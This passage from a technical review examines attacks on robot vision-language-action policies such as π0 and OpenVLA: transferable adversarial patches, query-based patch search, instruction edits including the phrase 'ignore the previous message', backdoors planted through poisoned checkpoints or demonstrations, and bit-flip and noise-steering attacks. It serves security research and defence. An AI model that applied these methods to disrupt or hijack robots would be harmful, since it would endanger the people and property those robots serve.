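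The "exact" patch uses only the victim's encoders. If gradients through the whole policy would do more damage to π0, the true R is lower than 0.17. Xu and colleagues do not name the base checkpoints, so it is unclear how much training separates each checkpoint from its victim.

In a separate test, the attacker had the victim's encoders but no images of the victim's tasks. The attacker computed patches on the Spatial suite and used them on the other three suites. Against π0, these patches caused failures in 48% of runs, compared with 52% for patches computed on the suite being attacked. The drop was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, from 73% to 55%. For π0, then, lacking the task images reduced the failure rate much less than lacking the fine-tuned weights did. A real attacker targeting a private robot would usually lack both, and the paper does not test that combination.

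### Between relatives

Lu and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA-OFT and obtained larger effects. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, trains one patch on OpenVLA to push the model's image features away from their clean values. Extra loss terms draw the model's attention to the patch and make it confuse the patch with words such as "pick up" or "left".

The researchers made patches with two versions of OpenVLA. One was the general model, trained on real robot recordings from BridgeData V2. The other was trained further on LIBERO's Long suite. The paper labels the results "physical" and "simulated" according to the training data of the model that produced the patch, but both sets come from runs in the LIBERO simulator.

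There were also two kinds of victim: four OpenVLA-OFT models, each trained on one LIBERO suite, and a single model trained on all four suites. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 100 runs per suite.

| Victim | No patch | Patch from general OpenVLA | Patch from OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0 | 61.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 98.3 | 40.3 | 5.8 |

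The patch from the general model is a second test of whether an attack transfers from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. When each suite had its own model, success fell to 61.5%, fairly close to the 70% implied by Xu and colleagues' figures for the same family. The single model trained on all suites was much more vulnerable to the same patch, so two policies with the same base and training recipe can differ widely in how much of the base model's vulnerability they inherit.

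A public model fine-tuned from the same base on tasks like the victim's was a better starting point than the base model. An attacker would therefore do well to look for one that the community has fine-tuned for a similar robot or job. However, the patches were also made from different images, simulated in one case and real in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The victim's tasks were public too, whereas a firm that packs its own products has no equivalent of LIBERO-Long for outsiders to download.

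We cannot calculate R because the transfer tables have no random-patch row. Occlusion probably explains little of the damage. Lu and colleagues chose patch positions that did not cover the objects, and in Xu and colleagues' tests a random patch reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance by only about 12 points.

When Lu and colleagues used the general OpenVLA to attack the four separate models, task success fell as the patch grew, from 80% when it covered 3% of the image to 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%. A bigger patch may therefore let an attacker compensate for not having the victim's weights, but it also hides more of the scene, and there is no random patch of the same size for comparison.

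Huang and colleagues set a harder goal than the attacks above, in which any failure by the robot counted as a success. They attacked VLAs that write out an intermediate plan before acting, such as a path, a box around the target object or a list of subtasks. Their patch is meant to replace that plan, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the attacker's task, for example picking up a knife when the user asked for a carrot.

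In one transfer test, Huang and colleagues used two checkpoints of MolmoAct, which outputs tokens. A patch succeeded in 48.05% of attempts on the checkpoint used to make it and in 18.39% on the other. Random noise achieved the attacker's task in about 1% of attempts in the main experiment, so R is roughly 0.37, which is substantial for such a specific goal. But they made the patch on a fine-tuned checkpoint and used it against the pretrained one, whereas the attacker they warn about has the pretrained checkpoint and wants to reach a private fine-tuned one. Transfer can depend on direction, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

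The other pair, two versions of InstructVLA, does not test fine-tuning. One version receives the robot's joint state as an input and the other does not. Success fell from 33.10% to 9.20%, with random noise at about 3%, so R is about 0.2. Huang and colleagues also scored how closely the robot's path followed the attacker's task and the user's:

score = (s_A − s_U) / (s_A + s_U)

s_A is the similarity of the path to the one the attacker wants, and s_U its similarity to the one the user wants. For MolmoAct, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.17, so after transfer the arm still tended towards the attacker's task. For InstructVLA, it went from 0.16 to −0.17, so the arm was mostly back on the user's task. Adding one input to a policy was enough to undo most of the attack.

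### Only the ancestor

Pang and colleagues' attacker has a public set of robot images and instructions and the model from which the target policy was built, but no robot policy. For the policies OpenVLA and UniVLA, that model is Prismatic-7B.

The attack has two parts. The first pushes each image feature away from its clean value at the point where the ancestor passes the features to its language model. The second targets the meaning of the instruction. For "pick up the red mug", the relevant words might be "mug" and "red". The ancestor normally uses a matrix to turn its final internal values into words. Pang and colleagues apply that matrix to the image features at a middle layer, which gives a score for how strongly each part of the image suggests "mug" or "red". The patch lowers those scores.

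Optimising both parts from the beginning worked badly, as the policy still succeeded in 47% of runs on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. When Pang and colleagues held back the second part until the first was mostly optimised, the policy's success rate fell to 39%.

The table gives average success rates in per cent on LIBERO. The blank patch is plain grey, so it shows the effect of simply covering part of the view.

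| Condition | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 93.1 |
| Blank patch | 48.2 | 74.4 |
| Random patch | 49.0 | 67.6 |
| EDPA, computed on the ancestor | 46.2 | 59.1 |
| Pang and colleagues' attack, LIBERO images | 33.2 | 46.0 |
| Pang and colleagues' attack, BridgeData V2 images | 32.9 | 46.9 |

A random patch also produces more than half of the total drop for both policies. The attacker gained the rest, 16 points for OpenVLA and 22 for UniVLA, from having the ancestor. That is a real effect for someone who knows the victim only by name and has seen nothing derived from it, and the same ancestor works for both policies. The last two rows also support Xu and colleagues' finding on data, since real-world images from BridgeData V2 worked as well as images from the benchmark on which the victims ran.

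The effect on any single action was small. Pang and colleagues measured how similar OpenVLA's actions were with and without a patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.48 with their patch and 0.52 with a random one, yet success rates on the same suite differed by 27 points. A plausible reason is that small errors build up over the many actions in a run until the gripper misses. Measuring the error in one action can therefore understate a transferred patch's effect on a whole task.

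The attacker has to pick the right base model. Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA with two other vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5 shares OpenVLA's language backbone but has a different vision encoder, and its patch left OpenVLA at 43.8%. PaliGemma-3B has a different language backbone and a vision encoder that only partly overlaps with OpenVLA's. Its patch left OpenVLA at 48.7%, the same as random noise. Most of the transfer therefore seems to depend on the vision encoder, and partial overlap was not enough. If a company does not disclose which model it built on, the attacker may have to prepare several patches and guess.

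The attack had almost no effect on π0.5, a denoising policy descended from PaliGemma. The policy succeeded in 96.6% of runs without a patch, 94.6% with a random patch and 93.6% with the combined attack. The most effective ancestor patch lowered its success rate to 92.2%.

Pang and colleagues suggest that both smoothing by the denoising steps and retraining contributed to the attack's failure on π0.5. Training π0.5 changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's parameters, so the two models may no longer be similar. They call these the conditions under which the attack fails, but they do not separate them by testing a heavily retrained policy without denoising or a lightly retrained one with it. A random or blank patch also hardly affected π0.5, though it lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 20 points, so π0.5 may just cope better with odd objects in view, which its second camera could help with.

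Results on π0 weaken the smoothing explanation. π0 also denoises, but patches made with its own encoders raised its failure rate from 15% to 46% in Xu and colleagues' tests. Denoising therefore does not stop every patch, though it might stop a weak one.

### A policy of a different kind

Some attackers may only have a public VLA that is unrelated to the victim. Lu and colleagues tested this case by using patches from OpenVLA against π0, which has a different backbone and training data and produces actions differently. π0's success rate fell from 92.0% to 86.0% with patches from the LIBERO-trained OpenVLA and to 83.5% with patches from the general one.

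They present this as evidence that their attack still helps in the hardest case, and it did beat the older attacks they compared. But the test had no random patch as a control. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a random patch of the same size lowered π0's success rate by about 5 points, so much of the 6 to 8.5 point drop here could come from having any patch in view. The figures are also somewhat noisy. Each average comes from 400 runs, and π0 succeeded 93.5% of the time with one of the older patches in view, which is more often than with no patch.

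*Hidden in Plain Sight* includes a control for π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens. UPA-RFAS made 26% of runs fail, while an ordinary picture of the same kind, with no attack in it, made 21% fail.

A result from Pang and colleagues suggests that a more closely related model is not always a better source for an attack. They also tried UADA, an older attack that computes a patch on OpenVLA by maximising the error in its actions. The patch lowered π0.5's success rate to 87.7% with LIBERO images and 82.9% with BridgeData V2 images. OpenVLA is unrelated to π0.5, yet its patch did more damage than any patch from PaliGemma, which is π0.5's ancestor.

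The important difference may be that OpenVLA is a robot policy and PaliGemma is not. Xu and colleagues noticed that patches computed on several VLAs look rather like a robot arm, and suggest that the vision encoders have learned to rely too heavily on the arm's appearance. If policies in general need to see where the arm is, a false arm could mislead many of them. Lu and colleagues, however, took the gripper-like textures they saw in UADA patches as a sign of overfitting to one model, which should hurt transfer. Their own patch did beat UADA on π0. The two results do not settle the matter, because Lu and colleagues computed their patch on OpenVLA, whereas Pang and colleagues had to run a cut-down version of that attack on PaliGemma.

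### Queries instead of weights

An attacker who can submit inputs to the victim and read its actions doesn't need to rely on a related model's resemblance to the victim. *Hidden in Plain Sight* compares this access with full access using one method, DURA.

DURA uses an image-generating diffusion model to keep the patch looking like an ordinary picture. (This model draws the patch. It is separate from the denoising in a robot policy.) At each step, the attacker needs to know how to change the picture so that the robot's actions move towards a chosen target, such as standing still. With the weights, backpropagation gives the direction. Without them, the attacker tries K random variations of the picture and computes

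g = (c/K) · Σ (L_k − b) · ε_k, summed over k = 1 to K.

ε_k is the kth random variation, L_k measures how far the resulting actions are from the target, b is a reference level such as the average of L, and c is a scaling factor. Variations that made things worse for the attacker get a positive weight and the attacker moves away from them. With enough queries, g points in nearly the same direction as a true gradient.

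The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed its task. The clean patch is an ordinary picture. The two OpenVLA rows are for patches made with different models, one trained on LIBERO and the other on BridgeData V2.

| Victim | No patch | Clean patch | DURA with weights | DURA with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, patch from LIBERO model | 23.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA, patch from BridgeData model | 23.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 79.3 |
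| π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100 | 100 |

Measured against the clean-patch baseline, the query-based attack had between two thirds and all of the effect of the attack that used the weights. On π0-FAST, it also did better than TMA, an older white-box attack that made 58% of runs fail, so a better search can matter more than access to the weights.

By default, DURA makes 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries for one patch. A robot that replans every half second would need more than 28 hours of continuous operation to answer that many, and the attacker would have to show it a different picture each time. DURA also puts each candidate into a batch of camera images, so the number of policy runs may be higher. In practice, the attacker needs a digital connection to the policy, or a robot of the same model in their own workshop. The attack weakens with fewer queries. In one of the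 paper's tests, 128 queries per update made 49% of runs fail.

Neither victim policy in these experiments uses denoising. With a denoising policy, the fresh starting noise would add random variation to every L_k. This would not bias g, but the attacker would need more queries for the same precision, and the paper's figures do not show how many more.

*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does test denoising policies, but its attacker edits the written instruction and leaves the image alone. A small language model learns by trial and error which edits make the simulated robot fail. It can change letters, swap words or add a clause. Wu and colleagues trained it on runs of π0.5, then tested it on unseen tasks with π0.5 and five other VLAs. The table shows the success rates in per cent for three flow-matching policies, with 60 runs per figure.

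| Victim | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 91.7 | 65.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.3 | 83.3 |

Across all six policies, success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The attack hurt π0 more than π0.5, the policy on which the attacker had trained, so the edits do not seem to exploit anything particular to π0.5. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose language model with the same editing tools but no such training, reduced success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for SABER, though it changed about twice as many characters. An attacker who can alter the instruction may therefore not need a related robot model.

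It is less clear that these failures reveal a weakness in the policies. There is no comparison with random edits, and an edit that replaces the name of an object may change what a sensible robot should do. Almost half of the successes disappeared in LIBERO's Goal suite, while success rates in the other three suites fell by 9 to 16 points. *When Alignment Fails* has a similar problem with fixed text added to the instruction. One addition made OpenVLA fail in 69% of runs on the Spatial suite, close to the 74% from text optimised with the model's gradients, but the paper's additions include phrases like "ignore the previous message". A robot that obeys such a phrase is following its instruction, so the vulnerable part is whatever lets a stranger write that instruction.

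### What fine-tuning distance does to an attack

Two of these papers used EDPA to attack OpenVLA on LIBERO but computed the patch on different models. Together, their results roughly show how an attack weakens as the source model becomes less similar to the victim.

| Source of the EDPA patch | Study | Failures with random patch (%) | Failures with EDPA (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
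| OpenVLA's own encoders | Xu and colleagues | 46.7 | 100 | 53.3 |
| OpenVLA's base model | Xu and colleagues | 46.7 | 75.1 | 28.4 |
| Ancestor, Prismatic-7B | Pang and colleagues | 51.0 | 53.8 | 2.8 |

The experiments differ in detail, and Pang and colleagues had to adapt EDPA to the ancestor, so only the steepness of the decline deserves much trust. Some of that decline comes from EDPA itself, which failed to extract useful information that the ancestor still contained. EDPA gained 2.8 points over a random patch, while the attack that Pang and colleagues designed for the ancestor gained 15.8. Future attacks may extract more.

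Lu and colleagues give a mathematical account of why anything transfers. Suppose that the victim's image features are roughly a linear function of the source model's features:

f_v(x) = f_s(x) · M + e(x)

f_v and f_s are the features of the victim and the source for image x, M is a fixed matrix, and e is what the linear function misses. If a patch shifts the source's features by Δ_s and the victim's by Δ_v, then

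‖Δ_v‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δ_s‖ − E

σ is the smallest singular value of M, the least by which M can stretch any vector, and E is the most that the patch can change e. With σ = 0.5 and E = 2, a patch that moves the source's features by 10 must move the victim's by at least 3. If further training raises E to 6, the bound becomes −1 and guarantees nothing.

In support, Lu and colleagues report that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, and that the strongest correlations between the two sets of features were close to 1. We can infer little about σ from either number, because σ depends on the direction in which the models agree least. A patch could move the source's features a long way in a direction that the victim has learned to ignore. Even if the victim's features do shift, the robot may still complete its task. The inequality describes how transfer can happen but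 does not predict how much will occur.

The length of fine-tuning is probably a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. If the owner freezes the vision encoder and trains only the later parts of the policy, the image features do not change, however long the training lasts. M is then the identity matrix and e is zero, so a patch disturbs the image features of the private and public policies identically. Only the later layers can reduce the damage. An owner who retrains the encoder may lose the similarity between the two models' features much sooner, depending on the training objective.

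Private fine-tuning protects a policy better when resistance to patches is one of its aims. Ordinary training rewards success on clean images. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder on images with patches, teaching it to produce the same features as it would without the patch. The average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 66%, and a random patch no longer had much effect. The failure rate on clean images rose by about 1.5 points.

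None of these studies varies the amount or kind of fine-tuning while holding the policy fixed. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also differ in their cameras, their pretraining and the way they output actions, so the low R for π0 may have little to do with how far it had moved from its base. The evidence on transferring image patches to denoising policies is thin. Patches made on π0's base beat a random patch by 4.5 points on π0, and patches made on π0.5's ancestor beat one by about 1 point on π0.5. Patches made on OpenVLA had an effect of 6 to 8.5 points on π0, but there was no random patch for comparison. The victims were all public checkpoints trained on LIBERO, used in place of private ones.

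A cleaner experiment would save checkpoints at intervals during a single fine-tuning run of one denoising policy, then attack each checkpoint with a patch optimized on the base model, a patch optimized on that checkpoint, and a random patch. Running it once with the vision encoder frozen and once without would show whether transfer depends more on changes to the encoder or to the rest of the policy. A company that has fine-tuned a public policy already has the base and fine-tuned models, so it can measure R for its own robot without publishing any weights.

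## The case that attackers would take another route

Many security practitioners think there are usually easier ways to make a robot fail than showing it an image computed from its policy's gradients. An attacker could instead cover the camera, publish a doctored policy, or break into the robot's computer. If these practitioners are right, it matters less which weights an attacker holds. The general argument is older than VLAs and comes from work on image classifiers, spam filters and phishing detectors.

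### Cheaper ways to fool a model

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than fifty papers on defending models against small perturbations. In nearly all of them, the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing example.

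Their best-known example involves stop signs. Other researchers had designed stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign, but an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss one can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. π0 failed in about 15% of Xu and colleagues' runs without any patch, so the attacker would not have to wait long.

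For robots, the closest equivalent to knocking over the sign is the random patch that researchers use as a control. On Chen and colleagues' Tool Hang task, a random patch harmed performance almost as much as an optimised one. Random patches harm π0 much less, but an attacker who can place a patch in front of a robot can often tape over its camera lens instead.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A security company then gave them the logs of a system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 the system had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to fool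 the classifiers. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names, or left the names out, none of which required computing a gradient.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that attackers weigh the resources each method requires against its likely gain. Research papers often ignore those resources. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences, 27% did not mention economics. Those that do often count queries, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but needed two people and 42 days, while one person used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

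Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many of these threats do not justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or ordinary security measures work better. They also name cases in which a robust model is necessary.

### How far the critique applies to robots

The phishing study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident wrong score and been left out, so the study was least likely to find the most successful attacks. They accept that they cannot be sure how anyone made the pages. In their 2023 conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

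The phishers also had no access to the detector's weights. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, gives such lack of access as one reason gradient attacks are impractical in that field. That reason doesn't apply when a robot runs a published checkpoint, and Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that attackers can easily learn about open systems.

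Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still optimise, because they can search for a damaging input without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the critique by considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, in an otherwise similar attack. DURA's query-based attack on VLAs also uses random changes.

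The argument about effort is also weaker when attackers can reuse one person's work. A universal patch is an image, so once someone has computed and published it, the next attacker only needs to print it and have some confidence that the robot runs a similar policy.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissents within the paper. He argues that the number of a model's errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. Waiting for π0 to drop something takes no effort, but the attacker can't choose when it happens, whereas a patch that works can cause the failure on demand.

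The defender's side of this disagreement comes down to a calculation. Suppose a defence lowers success by c points when nobody attacks and raises it by g points under attack. It pays for itself if attackers are present in more than a fraction

p = c / (c + g)

of runs. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA encoder cost about 1.5 points on clean images and gained 34 points under attack, so p is about 4%. Few robots face an attacker that often. But the formula counts every failure as equally bad, and an attacker who can choose the moment will choose an expensive one. If a failure under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

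### Publishing a doctored policy

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a policy instead of attacking the finished version. The policy then behaves normally until a trigger, a particular object or word, appears. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed such a backdoor for flow-matching VLAs in *FlowHijack* and tested it on π0. In their scenario, the attacker downloads a public checkpoint, fine-tunes it on data that includes poisoned examples, and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's robot, but the attack works only if the robot's owner chooses the doctored version.

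An and colleagues change the velocities that the network learns when the trigger is in view. For the first 40% of the denoising only, up to τ = 0.4, they replace the usual target velocity, A − w, with A* − w, where w is the starting noise, A is the correct chunk of actions and A* is a bad one. Another training term keeps the size of the velocities close to normal while their direction changes, so that the arm doesn't move at a suspicious speed. The bad chunk either sends the arm to a fixed pose or adds a small constant offset to the correct actions, enough to make the gripper miss.

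In the simplest case, the later steps reduce the early error, although An and colleagues say that they amplify it. In the earlier example, the chunk is a single number, 1 is the only right action, and denoising takes four steps from starting noise 0. Suppose the attacker wants −1 and controls only the steps at τ = 0 and τ = 0.25.

| τ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | |
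| A(τ) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two unaltered steps undo all the damage. But if +1 and −1 are both acceptable actions, the chunk is on the negative side by τ = 0.5, and an exact flow carries it on to −1. Alternatively, the network may continue the hijack into the later steps, since the trigger is still in view and the training as described does not teach the network the correct late directions for such images. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

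The attack works well in any case. The table gives percentages for the version with the small offset. The two triggers are the state of an object, such as an upside-down cup, and an object or detail in the background.

| LIBERO suite | Original π0, success | Object-state backdoor: success without trigger | Object-state backdoor: attack success | Background backdoor: success without trigger | Background backdoor: attack success |
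|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 85.2 | 82.8 | 64.4 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| Goal | 95.8 | 97.8 | 100 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Object | 98.8 | 98.8 | 73.1 | 96.4 | 66.7 |
| Spatial | 96.8 | 96.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 100 |

An and colleagues define attack success as the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present, but they can't be counting every failure. When they left out the hijacking term, attack success was 0% in all four suites, even though that policy failed about 16% of ordinary Long runs. The 0% still suggests that the trigger objects alone caused few failures. In the Goal suite, an upside-down cup set off the backdoor almost every time, while an upright or fallen one did so in only about 10% of runs.

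An owner who tests such a policy on ordinary tasks would probably notice nothing wrong. After 10,000 steps of further training on clean data, attack success for the fixed-pose version was still 68% on Goal, down from 100%, and 56% on Spatial, down from 73%.

By contrast, patches made with only the public base model did little more than random pixels against Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned π0. Private fine-tuning may therefore protect a robot much better against a transferred patch than against a backdoor already in the base model. However, An and colleagues tested the backdoor against fairly mild fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and clean data from the benchmark itself. A company that retrains the whole policy for a different robot might remove more of the backdoor.

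### A few bad demonstrations

An attacker can also poison the training data and let somebody else train the policy. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real robot arm with SmolVLA, a small public flow-matching VLA. The arm had to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They recorded 320 clean training episodes and added one or three poisoned ones, in which the instruction began with the made-up word "!Imperio" and every action was the same joint position.

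The table shows success rates in per cent. The trigger-word figures combine 90 runs per model, with the word at the start, middle or end of the instruction.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Ordinary instruction | Instruction with trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 | 27.8 |
| 1 | about 50 | 6.7 |
| 3 | about 50 | 0 |

In the first row, which is the control, the strange word nearly halved the success of a policy trained without poisoned episodes, so the poison accounts for only part of the drop. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved towards the brick but usually failed to finish the task. With three, it went to the fixed position instead. The word worked wherever it appeared in the instruction, although it had always come first in training.

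This attacker needs a way to get poisoned episodes into the victim's data, but doesn't need weights, gradients or control over the training program. Bühler and Schutera point to LeRobot, an open robotics platform whose community collection held 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes. At the same ratio of roughly 1%, an attacker would have to contribute around 230 poisoned episodes, which they could make by editing existing recordings. Nobody has tested whether the attack works at that scale. The experiment also poisoned the last stage of training, whereas a community collection might be used in an earlier stage, followed by fine-tuning on clean data.

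The need for a trigger word also limits the attack. An and colleagues rejected text triggers because an outsider can't easily insert a word into a user's instruction. Someone who can insert one might instead tell the robot to do something else. The hidden word would be useful mainly where someone checks instructions for harmful requests but would let a meaningless word through.

### Does open distribution favour poisoning?

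Open distribution helps with both patch attacks and poisoning. Anyone who can download a policy can use it to compute a patch. To poison it, an attacker has to upload a modified version or tainted recordings and persuade people to use them, even though the developer's original is available on the same terms. Poisoning is therefore easier where owners routinely build on other people's modified versions or pooled recordings than where they download only from the original developer.

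A popular poisoned policy could reach many robots at once, including robots whose owners keep their final weights private. But the attacker can't choose which robots those are, and may never learn where the policy is running. An attacker who wanted to target a particular warehouse would have to wait for it to install the poisoned policy. An attacker using an adversarial patch can choose the robot first, then try to find out which model it runs.

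Backdoors and adversarial patches also require different defences. Checking that a downloaded file matches the developer's original rules out a doctored copy, but does not reduce exposure to a patch computed on that original. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private makes a patch harder to compute, but does not remove a backdoor inherited from the base model.

Planting a backdoor is easy, but whether poisoning is the better choice depends on the attacker. It probably is for someone who wants to disrupt many robots and doesn't mind which. It could also suit an insider who supplies training data to a particular firm. For a passer-by with one target, open distribution of the weights makes the test-time attack easier.

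### Flipping bits in a running policy

An attacker who can run programs on the robot's computer has more options, such as altering the policy's weights while they are in memory. Some memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer, in which a program that repeatedly accesses certain cells can change bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to write to.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how many such changes a policy can withstand. They stored each weight as an 8-bit integer and chose bits by their estimated effect,

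gain = −g · Δ

where g is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to a weight and Δ is the change in that weight if the bit flips. For flow-matching policies, they computed g by backpropagating through every denoising step. The attacker picks the bits with the largest gains.

The table shows how many chosen bit flips reduced success to zero on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The last column shows the result of flipping 300 bits at random.

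| Policy | Form of output | Chosen flips needed | After 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | continuous actions, computed directly | 1 | actions almost unchanged |
| OpenVLA | action tokens | 3 | success 80%, from 88% |
| π0 | flow matching | about 100 | success about the same |
| π0.5 | flow matching | between 100 and 300 | success 97%, from 93% |

The denoising policies were far harder to break. Gao and colleagues suspect that denoising weakens the effect of a fault, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because π0.5 needed more flips to fail than π0 even though a single flip changed its actions more. The number of flips needed also depends on the attacker's search. With an earlier version of the attacker's loss, it took about 1,000 flips to stop π0, so with a better one it might take fewer than 100.

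Gao and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy on a real robot arm, with the task of putting a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with its normal weights, 16 with 100 random bit flips, and none with 100 chosen ones. They made these flips through software, not by causing faults in memory. One attack on graphics memory that they cite achieved eight flips, which is within the range that would stop the policies without denoising but far below what π0 or π0.5 required. The researchers state that they do not claim an attacker could produce 100 to 300.

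Zhao and colleagues used 68 flips to plant a backdoor in GR00T N1.7, the flow-matching policy mentioned earlier, and in OpenVLA-OFT. Sixty of the flips make one internal channel respond to a chosen object, and the other eight amplify that response until it disturbs the actions. In GR00T, the altered layers lie between the vision-language model and the denoising network, so the attack leaves the denoising weights unchanged. Across both policies and four LIBERO suites, attack success ranged from 90% to 100%, and task success on clean scenes fell by at most 1.5 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, a red mug was meant to cause failure, but an orange one also lowered task success to between 65% and 83%.

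The budget of 68 flips is not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures. Zhao and colleagues worked with 16-bit floating-point weights, where flipping one bit can make a weight enormously larger. Gao and colleagues tried to build a backdoor into an 8-bit policy but failed, because success on clean scenes also collapsed.

Bit flips are a poor example of an attacker avoiding white-box work. Both teams assume that the attacker knows the exact weights, and the random-flip results show why. Zhao and colleagues' search runs the model after each trial flip instead of using gradients, but it still needs a complete copy of the model. A bit-flip attacker needs the same knowledge of the model as someone making a printed patch, and must also get a program onto the robot's computer.

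### Choosing the starting noise

An intruder could choose the random noise from which the policy starts, without changing the weights. Research on this, like that of Wagenmaker and colleagues, aims to improve robots. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to the noise while keeping it close to the distribution used to train the policy. *LoRN* (2026) reports steering the noise in π0, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, and transferring steering models trained in simulation to a physical two-armed robot.

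An attacker could in principle reward failure instead of success. The effect would depend on how much the starting noise controls the policy's actions. Gao and colleagues changed the starting noise in random directions and compared the resulting change in the final action chunk with the change in the noise. The ratio was 0.16 to 0.38 for π0 and 0.04 to 0.22 for π0.5, so denoising removed most of the disturbance. However, an attacker would choose the direction and could cause a larger change than these averages.

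In the one-number example, an attacker who controls the noise gains nothing when only one action is right, and can choose between +1 and −1 when both are. Real policies are less exact, and Wagenmaker and colleagues' results show that the noise can decide whether a task succeeds. Still, someone who controls only the noise mostly chooses among motions the policy can already produce. They may be able to make the policy pick a bad grasp every time, but making it perform a motion unlike anything in its training would be much harder.

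### What an intruder gains by attacking the denoiser

Robots have conventional security flaws. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in the Bluetooth set-up system of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. A person within radio range could take full control of the robot's computer, and a compromised robot could infect others nearby. Earlier that year, the two had reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. These disclosures are not evidence that criminals used either weakness.

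An intruder with that much control has little reason to bother with denoising. For an observation o, someone who controls only the noise w can obtain the chunks

R(o) = { π(o, w) : w is any starting noise }

where π is the policy. An intruder who can overwrite the policy's output can send any chunk, whether or not it belongs to R(o). If the aim is to stop the arm or drive it into something, direct commands are simpler and more reliable, and they require no knowledge of the model.

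Sending commands is harder if the attacker wants the robot to do something skilful, such as picking up a particular object, because they would need their own software to interpret the camera images and plan the motion. The installed policy can already do both, and a VLA also takes written instructions. An intruder who can edit the instruction can therefore use the policy's skill by asking for a different object, without searching for suitable noise.

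Attacking the denoiser makes more sense when an intruder has limited access and cannot change the policy's output directly. A person who has tampered with a shared library that supplies random numbers may control only the noise. A program that can alter the weights by disturbing neighbouring memory through Rowhammer may have no permission to send commands.

Concealment is another possible motive. A separate safety controller may reject commands that look abnormal, and a chunk produced by the policy itself is more likely to pass. An and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests of a filter that rejects motions ending more than 10 centimetres from the target. The filter cut attack success for the fixed-pose backdoor from 100% to 18%, but the version with a small offset still succeeded 82% of the time. An intruder might accept the extra work of producing such small errors to cause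 months of unexplained dropped parts, but would not do so for a single dramatic failure.

### Attackers who never touch the software

The argument from intrusion assumes that the attacker can intrude. A visitor, a delivery driver or a cleaner may be able to stand next to a robot without having any access to its network. The attacker that Tae and Lee assume for their patch fits this description, since they need no control over the software. (The attacker in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* does need control of the camera stream.)

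| Route | Weights the attacker needs | Access to the robot's software | What has to happen at the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the camera | none | none | someone reaches the lens |
| Printed patch | exact or related | none | the patch comes into view |
| Poisoned policy | a public base | the owner installs it | the trigger appears |
| Poisoned demonstrations | none | the developer trains on them | the trigger appears |
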